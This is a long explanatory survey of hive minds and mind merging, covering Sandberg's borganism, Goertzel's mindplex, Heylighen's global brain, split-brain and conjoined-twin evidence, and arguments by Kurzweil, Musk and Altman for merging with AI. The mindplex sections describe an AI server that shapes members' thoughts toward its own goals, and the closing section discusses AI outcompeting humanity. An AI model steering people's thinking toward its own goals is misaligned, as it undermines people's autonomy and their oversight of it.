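Sandberg's essay *We, Borg* is this circle's fullest discussion of hive minds, and it treats them as an engineering problem. He took the word "borganism" from a 1996 text by Morrow, possibly the T. O. Morrow who had edited *Extropy* with More. Morrow defined a borganism as an organisation of formerly autonomous beings who have merged their wills to create "one, collectively conscious being". The word could also mean the political theory that people should create such beings.

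Sandberg says he calls the members of a borganism "units" because they lack individuality by definition. Later in the essay, however, units can have their own memories, values and personalities, and some remain individuals while belonging to a borganism. Morrow's definition describes something close to a hive mind, but much of what Sandberg says applies to merged minds in general.

Sandberg begins with examples from nature. Ants leave chemical trails that work as a shared map, stored on the ground instead of in any ant's head. The parts of the human brain cooperate so closely that people normally don't notice them, but when surgeons have cut the connection between the two hemispheres, the halves sometimes conflict. Sandberg infers that a borganism might be unaware of its own units. It could then mistreat them without malice, much as people pay no attention to their own cells.

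The character of a borganism would depend mostly on how much information its members exchange and who is connected to whom. At low bandwidth, people can tell each other what they intend to do. At higher bandwidth, they could share the deeper causes of their intentions, and then the chains of thought that lead to a decision. They could then plan together in a shared train of thought, and the borders between them would gradually fade. Sandberg's estimates of the bandwidth required cover an enormous range, and he does not know at what point a group would become one mind, or whether such a point exists.

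The number of links a hive mind needs depends on how its members are connected. If every member is linked to every other, a group of N members needs N(N − 1)/2 links, which grows roughly as N². A group of 1,024 would need 523,776 links, and doubling its size would roughly quadruple that number. Sandberg's alternative is a hypercube, a cube extended into more dimensions. An ordinary cube has eight corners, each joined to three others, and every corner is at most three steps from any other. In a hypercube with N members, each member has log₂ N links, and a message needs at most log₂ N steps to reach anyone. The total number of links grows only as N log₂ N. A group of 1,024 would have ten links per member, or 5,120 in total because two members share each link, and doubling the group would slightly more than double the total.

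Sandberg also points out that a collective has an optimum size if its members have to stop working to follow what the others are doing. If each member spent a thousandth of its time following each of the others, a group of 500 would spend about half its time keeping up, and would do about as much work as 250 people who ignored each other. Adding more members would reduce the total, and at 1,001 members no time would be left for work.

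So a large collective would probably have sparse connections, with most of its members not directly linked to one another. Such a collective could be a society of individuals or a single mind in which the individuals have disappeared. A neuron is linked to only a tiny fraction of the other neurons in its brain, and nobody thinks that this makes it a person. Sparse connections therefore don't show that the members would remain separate people, although Bernal made a similar inference from the density of connections inside each brain.

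Sandberg expects the best pattern of links between members to vary with the task. Psychologists have found that groups often do better than individuals on problems they can divide up, so a borganism could hand these to small temporary teams. For problems that are hard to divide, it might connect its members more tightly. A member could therefore be fairly independent in the morning and barely distinguishable from its neighbours by the afternoon. A special organiser could manage the links, like the Borg Queen in the film *Star Trek: First Contact*, who claims to bring order to chaos. Sandberg thinks that members could also regulate their own links, for instance through an internal market. An Extropian would prefer the market, because whoever controls the links controls what everyone else can think about together.

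Sandberg's most attractive design is a hierarchy of nested minds. Closely connected individuals form a larger individual, several of those form a still larger one, and so on. The higher levels exchange only abstract conclusions, which keeps the bandwidth low. He compares this to *Star Maker*, where inhabitants of a planet are both part of its mind and independent people. He suggests that members might join and leave at will, or stay permanently connected at some mental levels while keeping others private.

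Joining and leaving at will would be the better protection, because it would satisfy More's condition that members be free to leave. But Sandberg gives two reasons to expect that this freedom would not last in the closest unions. A member might come to depend on the others for so many of its mental processes that it could not function alone. The collective would also need a lot of mental coordination, which frequent arrivals and departures would disrupt. Even someone who managed to leave might struggle to remember or understand what they had thought as a member. Stapledon's Last Men avoid these problems mainly because he chose to write them that way.

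Sandberg warns that a harmful idea could spread through a borganism like a computer virus, because ideas travel quickly wherever people communicate intensely. Keeping outsiders away would not be enough, since the collective could produce such ideas by accident during ordinary thinking. Sandberg thinks some infection is probably unavoidable, and the best defence might be to cultivate harmless or helpful ideas that act as an immune system.

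Groupthink is another danger. A group that suppresses dissent can lose touch with reality while everybody in it agrees, and a borganism that had to keep its units in line would be prone to this. Sandberg thinks that very high bandwidth might help, because members could examine how a colleague had reached a conclusion instead of just hearing it. That would be an advantage over a committee, but only if some members were still independent enough to reach a different conclusion.

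Members who keep some autonomy might also exploit the group, as people do when they slack off on a shared project because nobody can trace who did what. Successful cheating would spread as fast as any other idea. Sandberg's simple remedy is accountability, and he notes that a borganism's network would be ideal for recording what everybody is doing. But the collective would also need dissenters to avoid groupthink, so its surveillance would have to distinguish them from cheats. Human institutions often fail to do this, and a dissenter inside a borganism would be unable to think in private.

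Sandberg concludes that whether becoming a borganism is desirable seems to depend on how much one values individuality and autonomy. People who treat these as central values will reject it, and an extreme individualist might even think it right to disrupt a borganism to free its units. The answer is less clear if members join voluntarily and keep a sense of individuality, though an extreme individualist would still say that the borganism stunted them. Sandberg sees fewer objections for people who do not regard autonomy as fundamental. The main one is that the borganism's goals might drift away from its founders' goals, a worry he supports by comparing multicellular life with single cells.

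This makes the disagreement sound more like a matter of taste than it is. A person could value autonomy above everything and still join a borganism, if there were good evidence that members kept theirs. Someone who cared very little for autonomy might refuse because they expected to die in the process or be miserable afterwards. The choice depends largely on what would happen to the members, which the essay covers in less detail than how they would be connected. Sandberg doesn't think doubts will prevent the experiment. He says borganisms would be useful in some situations, which he thinks is usually enough to ensure that some group will eventually create one. He ends with the Borg's slogan, "Resistance is futile", though he argues earlier that unwilling members would probably be more trouble than they were worth unless the collective could standardise their minds.

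### Goertzel's mindplex

In *Mindplexes* (2003), Goertzel described a merged mind that would seem to fully satisfy individualists. He called it a mindplex, a name suggested by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a younger Extropian who wrote about AI. A mindplex is a collection of intelligent systems that constantly exchange large amounts of information. Each member has its own consciousness and controls its own behaviour, and the collective also has a consciousness and a powerful control system of its own.

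Goertzel says that in a mindplex "neither level is dominant", meaning neither the whole nor the individual minds within it. He contrasts this with a healthy human mind, where the whole dominates its parts even if the person has several subpersonalities. He also contrasts it with a human society, where the individuals dominate and any group mind thinks much more crudely than they do.

That phrase is part of the definition, and defining a merged mind whose members keep their own minds doesn't show that one could exist or that it would stay that way. Each claim needs its own argument. Goertzel comes closest to giving one in an example involving Novamente, an AI system he was building. He imagined a community of Novamentes that could send one another pieces of their minds directly. But each concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which get theirs in the same way, so a Novamente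 might have to transmit its entire mind to convey one thought exactly. Goertzel's solution was a shared vocabulary, stored on a special server. A Novamente could explain its private idea of "crazy", for example, by relating it to the community's standard ideas of "unusual" and "dangerous".

Goertzel then proposed giving the server a full mind, with feelings and goals. The server would develop the shared vocabulary instead of just storing it. Since the Novamentes would think in the shared language as well as communicate in it, the server would influence their thoughts. Goertzel concluded that this system clearly met the definition of a mindplex.

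If Novamentes could be conscious at all, the example makes it plausible that a collective and its members could have minds at the same time, but it gives no reason to expect a balance of power between them. Goertzel describes the server's contents as a kind of weighted average of its members' minds, so the members would have some influence on it. But in a community of a million, each member would contribute very little to that average, while the server would affect almost everything the member said and much of what it thought. Goertzel says that the members are "not borg-ified" but that the servers continually nudge them. He had very little faith in anyone's ability to predict how the psychology would work out, including his own.

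In the human version, an AI at the centre of the internet would form ideas from what people wrote and guide those people in pursuit of its own goals. It would not force anyone to do anything, but people who wanted to use the same databases, mailing lists and vocabulary as everybody else would have to take part in its activities. Goertzel thought this need not be more oppressive than belonging to an ordinary social group, but conceded that there were massive uncertainties.

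By 2015 Goertzel was less reassuring. In *Is a Human Borg-Mind Inevitable?* he answered "kinda" and predicted that some sort of mindplex would very likely sideline individual humans. His argument was economic, though he had once told the Extropians that human relations were not all economic. Organisations grow when it is easy to form links between people. Hiring a stranger is quick, whereas building a friendship or a shared sense of purpose is slow, so organisations that run on money are the largest and most powerful. Brain-computer interfaces could change this by letting people take in one another's thoughts and feelings directly. Groups connected this deeply would outperform companies, whose contracts and salaries convey people's real aims very badly. Goertzel expected this to end corporations, and perhaps individuals as we know them.

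Goertzel predicted a network of tightly bound group minds that occasionally reshuffle or merge, rather than a uniform Borg. He thought a single undifferentiated mind would be bad at solving problems. In some computer programs that imitate evolution, separate populations of candidate solutions find better answers than one large population does, because each explores in its own direction. This is a good argument for having more than one mind in the world, but it gives no reason to preserve individuality within each group, since only the groups have to differ from one another. His 2015 definition of "mindplex" still leaves members with a consciousness and will of their own, but he now called it a very broad term that covers some arrangements close to the Borg.

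The order in which technologies arrive would also matter a great deal. If powerful interfaces came first, people would form mindplexes and decide later how far to fuse with advanced AI. If the AI came first, Goertzel thought most people who wanted to merge would merge with it directly, and only those who valued humanity but not individuality would form human mindplexes. Complete fusion with a much more powerful AI would make the human part of the resulting mind relatively insignificant, whether one person had merged or a thousand.

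### Heylighen and the global brain

Francis Heylighen, who had worked with Turchin and Joslyn on super-beings, offered a gentler picture. In 1996 he and Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, a small circle of researchers. Heylighen's *The Global Brain FAQ*, written for Principia Cybernetica, defines the global brain as the intelligent network that people form with their computers and communication links. Nobody controls it, and its thinking is spread over all its parts. Heylighen had modest methods in mind. For example, a website might strengthen the links between pages that the same people tended to visit, much as a brain strengthens connections it often uses.

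Heylighen knew that this reminded people of Stalin and the Borg. In Principia Cybernetica's *The superorganism* (2000), he replied that existing trends led towards more freedom, democracy and decentralisation. As societies become more complex, people can choose from more occupations and ways of life, and as organisations come to depend on one another, it gets harder for any of them to dominate. He thought the Soviet Union was a poor comparison because it lacked feedback. Its planners issued commands with little regard for the results, and could never work out how many left shoes the population needed. But this shows only that one kind of collective was inefficient, and a better-informed one would not necessarily leave people freer.

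Heylighen's main answer to the Borg relies on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Roughly, a system can cope with only as many kinds of disturbance as it has suitable responses for. A heater that can only warm a room can't help on a hot day. Heylighen inferred that a global organism would do best if its members made their own decisions and used many different strategies. Even ants have to stray from established trails, or the colony would starve when the food there ran out.

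This is the best-supported claim that members would keep their minds, because it gives the collective a reason to preserve differences between them. But a system can have variety without giving its components freedom. The immune system, for example, depends on an immense range of cells, none of which chooses its own path. The law also makes autonomy valuable only as a means to variety. If a global brain could get a wider range of strategies from AI systems than from people, the law would give it no further reason to preserve people's independent thought. In 2000 Heylighen dismissed the fear that AI might replace humanity. He argued that a brain plus something else will always be greater than the something else alone, but that does not follow if the brain slows the rest down.

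Heylighen answered the complaint that any collective restricts freedom by pointing to traffic rules. Drivers give up the right to use the wrong side of the road, and in return they can go almost anywhere. The comparison works well for the internet of 2000, whose common standards governed how people sent messages but not what they thought. It works less well for the direct neural interfaces he expected in the longer term. These would sense and enhance people's thoughts, so the rules would apply to thinking as well as communication.

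He also insisted that an intelligent web could only give advice. He thought people would gladly take most of it, and that hermits could stay outside the network. But he expected members to gain such an advantage that others "will have to imitate them if they don't want to be left behind". In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he still predicted that people would become ever freer as they became more tightly integrated into a collective intelligence. Both could be true of a network that recommends web pages. But if the network began to do people's thinking for them, their freedom would depend on whether they could reject its advice and still make a decent living.

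## Could two human minds be joined at all?

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) set out to show that two human minds could in principle be joined. They had found little serious discussion of the question, though novelists had described joined minds for decades. They acknowledged leaving out many details that only experiments could settle. Their model was the ordinary human brain, whose left and right hemispheres communicate through the corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibres, and normally share one stream of conscious thought. If this connection lets two hemispheres form one mind, a similar connection might let two brains do the same.

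The best evidence comes from people who have had their corpus callosum surgically cut, and from one pair of twins born with connected brains. It is stronger evidence that two people could share sensations than that they could become one mind.

### Three ways to link two brains

The most direct method would be to run artificial connections from one brain to the other. The corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of a brain, contains 200 to 250 million axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from nerve cells. Sotala and Valpola guessed that two people would need a link of similar size, "probably at least millions" of connections. They expected the pair to become one mind with a single focus of attention, because a biological brain does not seem able to run several conscious trains of thought at once.

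Sotala and Valpola give the example of an economist who joins minds with a physicist. While directly linked, the two might notice a parallel between their subjects that neither could have seen alone, but they could no longer think about two problems at the same time. They would have no separateness at all until someone switched the link off. There would then be two minds again, and neither could use what the other's brain had stored.

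Sotala and Valpola preferred to use exocortices. Each person would first get an artificial extension of their own brain and spend months or years growing used to it. Engineers would then connect the two devices. An exocortex could keep several patterns of activity from interfering with one another while storing what each of them learned in a common memory. The economist and the physicist could then pursue separate thoughts and draw on everything that either of them knew. An exocortex might also take over from an ageing brain bit by bit until the person existed only in the device, which would be a slow form of uploading. (Whether it would still be the same person is a separate question.)

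The remaining route starts with two people who have already become software. If one computer is running both Albert's brain and Bob's, linking a neuron in Albert to a neuron in Bob might be no different in kind from linking two neurons in Albert. This requires no surgery, but the programmer still has to decide which of Bob's neurons to connect to which of Albert's, and their brains have organised themselves separately for decades. Sotala and Valpola suspected that exocortices would arrive before full uploading, since medical research on artificial senses and limbs was already funding the early steps.

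### What an exocortex would have to get right

The exocortex route depends on three assumptions about the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Sotala and Valpola assumed that nearly all of it works by variations on one basic method, so engineers could build an artificial piece without first understanding hundreds of different methods. They acknowledged considerable debate over whether the cortex's small circuits are alike, but thought the differences came from specialisation.

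Their main evidence was that cortex can learn to handle unfamiliar input. When experimenters rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals to the region that normally processes sound, that region developed representations of what the animals saw. Mice, which normally have two-colour vision, learned to use a third light-sensitive pigment when they were born with an added gene for it. Adult humans can learn to see in a limited way through a device that presses patterns onto the tongue, which tickles at first but starts to feel like seeing with practice.

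These experiments show that the cortex is adaptable, but not that it all runs on one method or that anyone could copy that method. People learn to use the tongue display, which contains nothing like a cortex, so a brain might learn to exchange signals with an exocortex even if this assumption is false. The assumption matters more for the stronger claim that an exocortex could do the cortex's work and eventually replace it.

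Age is another difficulty. An adult who suffers damage to the brain region for colour vision can permanently lose the ability to see colours, whereas a young child's brain would probably compensate. Sotala and Valpola suggested that an exocortex could stay adaptable, for example by adding new areas as the old ones became specialised. That would help, though it would not make the owner's brain more adaptable.

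They also assumed that attention works by what neuroscientists call biased competition. Suppose somebody wakes in the night and sees a shape by the door that could be a coat or a man. The two interpretations compete in the visual cortex. If the regions for hearing register a sound like breathing, their signals strengthen the second interpretation, and it wins. Because every region influences the others like this, most of the cortex tends to settle on the same object or event at any moment. Computer models built on this principle have reproduced many features of attention, including how people search a scene for a particular thing.

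An exocortex that followed the same rules, with enough connections to affect the outcome in other regions and be affected by them, would take part in the competition like any other region. Sotala and Valpola concluded that it would become part of the same mind. They expected this to take time, because a region of cortex has to learn from experience what its neighbours' signals mean. They compared the process to learning a skill or recovering from a brain injury.

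Biased competition explains how a brain selects what to attend to, but many things outside the brain also affect that selection. A friend who whispers "it's only your coat" can affect it without becoming part of your mind. Sotala and Valpola would presumably answer that the friend's influence is slow and one-way, while an exocortex would constantly exchange signals with the cortex. That difference is real, but they offered no way to tell how fast or dense the exchange has to be. They also set aside the question of why brain activity feels like anything, so their argument covers how two systems could behave as one mind and leaves open whether there would be one experience.

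Sotala and Valpola's final assumption was that the cortex can move knowledge from one area to another. Memories form in the hippocampus, deep in the brain, and gradually become established in the cortex without the person noticing. Some mammals sleep with one hemisphere at a time, and memories of what happened seem to reach the sleeping half only after both have been awake together. Sotala and Valpola inferred that memories could pass into an exocortex unnoticed too. But in both examples, the memories move between regions that have been parts of one brain since before birth.

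Sotala and Valpola proposed a standard interface that each person would learn once, like a language, and could then use with anyone else who had learned it, so strangers might not have to start from nothing. It resembles the shared vocabulary that Goertzel gave his AI systems. Tastes, images and whole remembered episodes might pass between people much faster than words could describe them. This would make exocortices useful long before any minds merged, because people could communicate very well through the interface and still be separate people.

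### What happens when surgeons divide a brain

Sotala and Valpola described a direct link as a split-brain operation in reverse. In the original operation, surgeons cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Each hemisphere receives touch from the opposite hand and sight from the opposite half of the visual field, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that a split-brain patient who closes her eyes and holds a comb in her left hand cannot say what it is, but if someone tells her to use the object, she combs her hair.

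Many neuroscientists concluded from experiments like this that the operation leaves two minds in one skull, only one of which can talk. In The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, a patient tries to say how many seizures she has had since her surgery. Her right hand holds up two fingers, and her left hand reaches over and forces them down. Eventually she holds up three fingers on one hand and one on the other, the hands begin to fight, and she ends up in tears.

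Sotala and Valpola took the two-minds interpretation for granted, but the psychologist Yair Pinto and his colleagues challenged it in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients whose brain scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare an object on the left of their visual field with one on the right. But they could tell when something had appeared anywhere in view, and did much better than chance at indicating what it was, where it was and which way it pointed. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in words, even on trials where they were confident. If each patient had two minds, the one that talks should have known nothing about objects on the left. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two perceivers.

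In Neuroscience News' *Split Brain Does Not Lead to Split Consciousness*, Pinto estimated that the separated hemispheres exchange perhaps one bit per second, the equivalent of one yes-or-no answer. If a person can remain one perceiver on so little information, something other than a fast connection between the hemispheres must make a mind single. Joining two people with millions of fibres might therefore let them share a great deal of information and still leave two perceivers.

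Other researchers think the hemispheres cooperate indirectly. One hemisphere might move the eyes or a facial muscle slightly, and the other might pick up the cue. Patients usually take part in experiments years after their operations, so they have had time to learn to do this. Each hemisphere also has some control over the arm on its own side, and the operation leaves many deeper connections in place.

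In *Split-Brain*, a joint review by supporters of both interpretations, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) agreed that the evidence could not show whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two. They proposed asking a patient to choose freely among four options, each signalled by imagining a different activity, while a scanner reads each hemisphere's choice separately. Two independent agents would often choose differently. Researchers could try the same test on a pair of linked people, but matching answers would be harder to interpret, because two separate people could also match if one overheard the other's choice and went along with it.

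The review also considers answers between one and two. Some philosophers have suggested that a patient has something like one and a half points of view, or that two agents share some experiences and decisions but not others. If a divided brain can be in such a state, perhaps two linked brains can too, and there might be no moment at which two people become one.

The leading theories of consciousness also differ on what a link would do. According to integrated information theory, a system is a conscious agent when a measure of how strongly its parts are integrated reaches a peak. Two linked brains would stay two agents until the pair was more integrated than either brain alone, and a joint agent would then replace them. Under global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely from a central hub, so the pair would presumably need a common hub to form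 one mind. Under recurrent processing theory, one mind can contain experiences that are not integrated with each other, so even perfect communication between two brains would not settle how many minds there were.

### How much connection is enough

In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested four new patients with simple bedside tasks. Surgeons had completely cut the corpus callosum in three of them. In the fourth, known as BT, the surgeon left about one centimetre of fibres at the back, stopping early because an artery was becoming congested.

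In one test, an experimenter touched a finger on one of the patient's hands, and the patient had to indicate the same place on either that hand or the other. A patient called TJ was right 26 times out of 26 when she answered with the touched hand, but only 4 times out of 30 with the opposite hand. When given an object to hold in her left hand, she insisted she felt nothing there. The other two patients with complete cuts also did well with the touched hand and poorly with the opposite one, while BT scored ten out of ten with both.

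BT did as well as a person with an intact brain in every kind of test, though Bekir and colleagues had expected him to manage only the visual tasks, since anatomists associate the back of the corpus callosum with sight. He named four of five objects placed in his left hand, and on nine trials out of ten he correctly reported whether the experimenter was holding up the same number of fingers on both sides of his visual field. In the companion study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres was still coordinated across wide areas in patients with some fibres left, including one with only a centimetre. This coordination had broken down in patients with complete cuts.

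These results count against Pinto's claim that the half that talks knows what is on the left. The three patients with complete cuts showed the classic deficits, and Bekir and colleagues suspect that Pinto's patients were cueing themselves. But a person can fail to pass information between hemispheres and still be one perceiver, so the new tests do not settle how many minds these patients have. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, argue that the operation splits automatic processes but leaves conscious ones unified.

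BT's case suggests that a link between two minds could be much smaller than the whole corpus callosum. Michael Miller, who worked on both of the new studies, told Fernandez that the brain needs "only a small bundle" of the fibres for full synchrony. Miller does not know whether there is a critical number of fibres, or whether unified consciousness is all or nothing. BT is also only one patient, and he did a few trials of each task about six years after his operation. Other patients with a similar remnant still had some deficits when researchers tested them within months of surgery, so BT's brain may have needed time to reroute its signals.

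BT's remaining fibres also had an advantage that an implant would lack: they had grown in the right places, between two hemispheres that had worked together for 22 years before the surgery. The arrangement of the fibres may matter as much as their number. *Parallel Wires*, a study of visual fibres in the human corpus callosum with supporting experiments in mice, found that signals from the two sides of the visual field travel in separate parallel streams. A million connections between the wrong cells might produce only noise. BT's case shows that very little connection can keep a mind together, but making one mind out of two people may take far more.

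Some people are born without a corpus callosum, and they often show none of the deficits that follow surgery to cut it, probably because their brains organised themselves differently from the start. So the number of fibres is a poor guide to how unified a mind is unless we also know when the brain gained or lost them.

### Two girls who share a thalamus bridge

The case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan is the nearest thing to a natural experiment in joining two brains. The twins were born in Vancouver in October 2006 with fused skulls and a bridge of tissue between their brains (Grierson, 2011, *What does the future hold for the Twins Who Share a Brain?*). Their neurosurgeon believes the bridge connects one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the cortex.

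Dominus (2011) spent five days with the family for *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, when the girls were four. Krista gulped her juice, and Tatiana, who was looking elsewhere, put a hand below her breastbone and said "Whoa!" Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana does not. The family discovered this when Krista was eating ketchup and Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue. When their mother put a thermometer in Krista's mouth, Tatiana complained.

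The strongest physical evidence is a test the neurosurgeon did when the twins were two. He covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. Krista's electrodes recorded a strong response from the back of the head, where the brain processes vision, and the test also worked with the girls' roles reversed. He did not publish the results. Some neuroscientists told Dominus that scalp electrodes are too imprecise to show which region was responding, though most would agree that any response suggested a connection. At the time, nobody had done a controlled study.

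*Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds* (Sebo, 2022) relays more striking reports: the twins say that they can see through each other's eyes and think each other's thoughts, and one of them can control three of the arms and legs that an observer would expect to divide evenly. Shared thoughts would matter most, because they would affect the girls' judgement as well as their senses. They are also the hardest to check, since two sisters who have never been apart would often guess each other's thoughts.

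Nobody who met the girls seems to have doubted that there were two of them. Their mother described Tatiana as more light-hearted and Krista as "more of the bully". Krista told Dominus that she loved being stuck to her sister, but later that day Tatiana sounded distressed when she said that she was stuck. At other moments the boundary between them was less clear. The girls were drawing with one sheet of paper each when Krista announced, "I have two pieces of paper," and both of them agreed.

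The Hogans may have something like the imaginary sisters' shared burn, but it matters whether they have one sensation between them or one each. According to the neurosurgeon, a signal from Tatiana's eyes splits at the thalamus and travels to each girl's visual cortex, perhaps reaching Krista's a few milliseconds later. On that account, the girls would seem to have two very similar experiences with a common cause, like two televisions receiving the same broadcast, and their minds would remain almost entirely separate.

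The philosopher Tom Cochrane (not the surgeon) thinks the twins are more likely to be distinct subjects who have some experiences in common, but he concedes in *A case of shared consciousness* (2020) that practical tests cannot show this directly. A post on Oxford University Press's blog argues that surgeons could connect two brains so that their owners share a single conscious state, and cites the twins as evidence. The strobe test result fits either account, because the test detects activity in a brain and does not measure how many experiences there are.

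Even on Cochrane's account, the twins are at most a merged mind, which is far from a hive mind. Their case suggests that people can share at least some sensations without losing their individuality, but it doesn't show that two adults could acquire the same ability. The girls' brains grew around the bridge, and their doctors believe that each has had to adapt to sensations from the other's body. At four they were about a year behind in their development, which did not surprise the doctors. An adult who suddenly began to taste what someone else was eating would have to make the same adjustment with a much less adaptable brain.

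The twins are also relevant to the split-brain debate. One explanation for the unity Pinto observed is that deep connections below the cortex hold a divided brain together. The Hogans have a connection at roughly that depth, and it has not made them one person. A conference abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Schedule of Events* (2025) also reports that, in models of the brain, deep connections alone could not support widespread coordination between the hemispheres. Neither result is decisive, but linking two people's thalami probably would not unify their minds.

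### How far short are electrodes?

When Sotala and Valpola wrote, a person with paralysis had used an array of 96 electrodes to operate a robotic hand by thought. Cochlear implants, with only 16 to 22 electrodes, let many deaf people understand ordinary speech, which shows how much a brain can learn to do with a crude signal. But a cochlear implant only has to deliver sound to one person. Sotala and Valpola put the technology of the time several orders of magnitude below what merging would need, and called closing that gap a matter of scaling up.

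An implant with 1,024 electrodes would have about ten times as many as that array. The lower estimate for the corpus callosum is 200 million axons, about 195,000 times the number of electrodes in the implant. Matching it would take 17.6 doublings. How long this would take depends on the doubling time, and the table illustrates two ordinary rates and one that might be possible during a takeoff.

| Connections needed | Doublings from 1,024 | Doubling every 7 years | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 3 months |
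|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.9 | 70 years | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| 20 million | 14.3 | 100 years | 29 years | 3.6 years |
| 200 million | 17.6 | 123 years | 35 years | 4.4 years |

If BT is a good guide and a tenth of the fibres would be enough, engineers would save only about three doublings. The rate of progress matters much more than the exact target. At a doubling every seven years, nobody now alive is likely to see an implant that matches the corpus callosum, but at a doubling every three months, it would arrive within about five years.

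Counting electrodes this way overstates what the implant can do. An axon runs from one particular cell to others, while an electrode sits among many cells and may pick up several at once. Each artificial connection would also need a contact in each brain, one to read the signal and one to write it. Two hundred million connections would therefore need two hundred million contacts in each person's head, and these would have to work for years without damaging the tissue around them.

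Sandberg estimated that speech and body language together carry 10 to 100 bits per second. He put the theoretical capacity of the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, at about 10¹⁰ bits per second, between a hundred million and a billion times faster. He thought 10¹⁰ was also a likely figure for a connection deep enough to make two people parts of the same mind. His upper limit, for two brains connected to each other as densely as a single brain is connected internally, was 10¹⁸. But he noted that, by some estimates, only about 100 bits per second reach consciousness, so a much slower link might be enough.

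Sandberg's figure works out to about 50 bits per second for each of 200 million axons. If an electrode could carry as much as an axon, a 1,024-electrode implant would transmit about 51,000 bits per second, at least 500 times as much as speech. But the signals would be of little use until the receiving brain had learned what they meant, whereas two people who share a language have already spent years learning it.

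A good office network cable can carry ten billion bits per second. Nearly all the difficulty in connecting the two people is at the ends of the cable, where the signal has to enter and leave living tissue.

### What a takeoff could speed up

A takeoff would help most with that kind of engineering. AI researchers working at many times human speed could design smaller electrodes, better surgical robots and software to translate between one brain's activity and another's. Doublings that would otherwise take decades might take a few years, as in the last column of the table. Sotala and Valpola wrote that making connectors small enough for millions of them to fit may be one of the largest hurdles, and superhuman engineers should do well at that sort of problem.

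The brains at either end would still learn at their own pace. Sotala and Valpola expected a person to need at least days, and more probably months or years, to grow together with an exocortex. Miller suspects that most of BT's reorganisation happened in the first year after surgery. Better devices might shorten this time with clearer signals or better training, but designing them faster would not. Each failed design could also use up a year of another patient's time, or injure them.

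Faster research might reveal sooner whether two adult brains can unify at all, but it would not change the answer. If adult brains lack the flexibility, a superintelligence might find drugs or other treatments to restore it. It would still need a way to tell whether it had made one mind or two people in very close communication. After more than half a century, neuroscientists still haven't agreed on how to tell whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two. That seems to be due more to a lack of tests that could distinguish the possibilities than to a lack of researchers.

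Linking uploads would avoid most of the biological delays. If software brains ran a thousand times faster than living ones, a year of learning to think together would take less than nine hours. Programmers could also copy a pair of uploads many times, try a different link on each pair and delete the pairs that went wrong. Sotala and Valpola noted that uploads might agree to this if they regarded the deletion of a copy as no worse than brief amnesia. Others would call it killing the unsuccessful test subjects. So a takeoff would speed up merging much more for people who had already become software than for two people who wanted to join their minds but keep their own brains.

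## Why do some technologists want people to merge with AI?

The technologists who have put the most money and publicity behind merging mainly want to join people to AI, and say much less about joining people to each other. The best known are Ray Kurzweil, who works at Google; Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink; and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They disagree about methods and dates, but all argue roughly that AI will outgrow unaided humans, that people who merge with it will keep up by growing too, and that merging is therefore safer than competing.

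### Kurzweil's growing person

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) dismisses much human thought as "derivative, petty, and circumscribed". He predicted that by the end of this century the nonbiological portion of "our intelligence" would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. He calls the machines ours because he expects people to have them inside their heads, as nanobots, robots small enough to work among brain cells. A pessimist might describe the same machines as AI that had left humanity far behind. Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* (2016) quotes Kurzweil's forecast of a "gradual transfer of our intelligence, personality, and skills" to the nonbiological portion.

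Kurzweil can call this a transfer because he thinks a person is a pattern rather than a particular lump of matter. In Edge's *What Is Your Question? ... Why?* (2002), he pointed out that his body constantly replaces its matter, so that "all that persists is my pattern". If he is right, machines could continue and extend the pattern. But he saw a difficulty. He accepted that a perfect copy of him would not be him, and noticed that replacing someone bit by bit ends in the same state as copying them and destroying the original.

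Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* is subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. He told Science Friday that he still expected AI to pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse like a human, by 2029, and the singularity to arrive in 2045, when people's awareness would extend from their own brains into the cloud. By then, according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he expects people to be "a million times smarter". If that figure measures anything like capacity, the original brain would supply about a millionth of the resulting mind. Kurzweil himself said in WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain* that the non-biological portion "will predominate". He regards the change as growth and doesn't see AI as a rival. "AI is going inside ourselves", he said in an interview that PC Gamer reported with some alarm in *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*.

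### Musk and Altman on being left behind

At Neuralink's first public presentation, in July 2019, Musk said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough link to their brains would give them the option to "go along for the ride". His argument is mostly about bandwidth. He thinks of a phone as a part of the mind with a very poor connection, because people can take in a picture at a glance but have to type replies with their thumbs.

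In interviews, Musk has described digital devices as a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system, which handles emotions and drives, and the cortex. The cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system, yet it devotes much of its effort to satisfying the limbic system's drives. Musk hopes that AI could serve people's wishes in the same way. The analogy is not a good answer to the fear that the most intelligent part always takes over, because the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and neither can survive without the other, while an AI in a data centre would keep running if its user died.

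Altman's *The Merge* (2017) makes the safety argument most directly. Altman wrote that superhuman AI will happen unless humanity destroys itself first, and that two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team whose members care about each other. Without a merge, he wrote, people might turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

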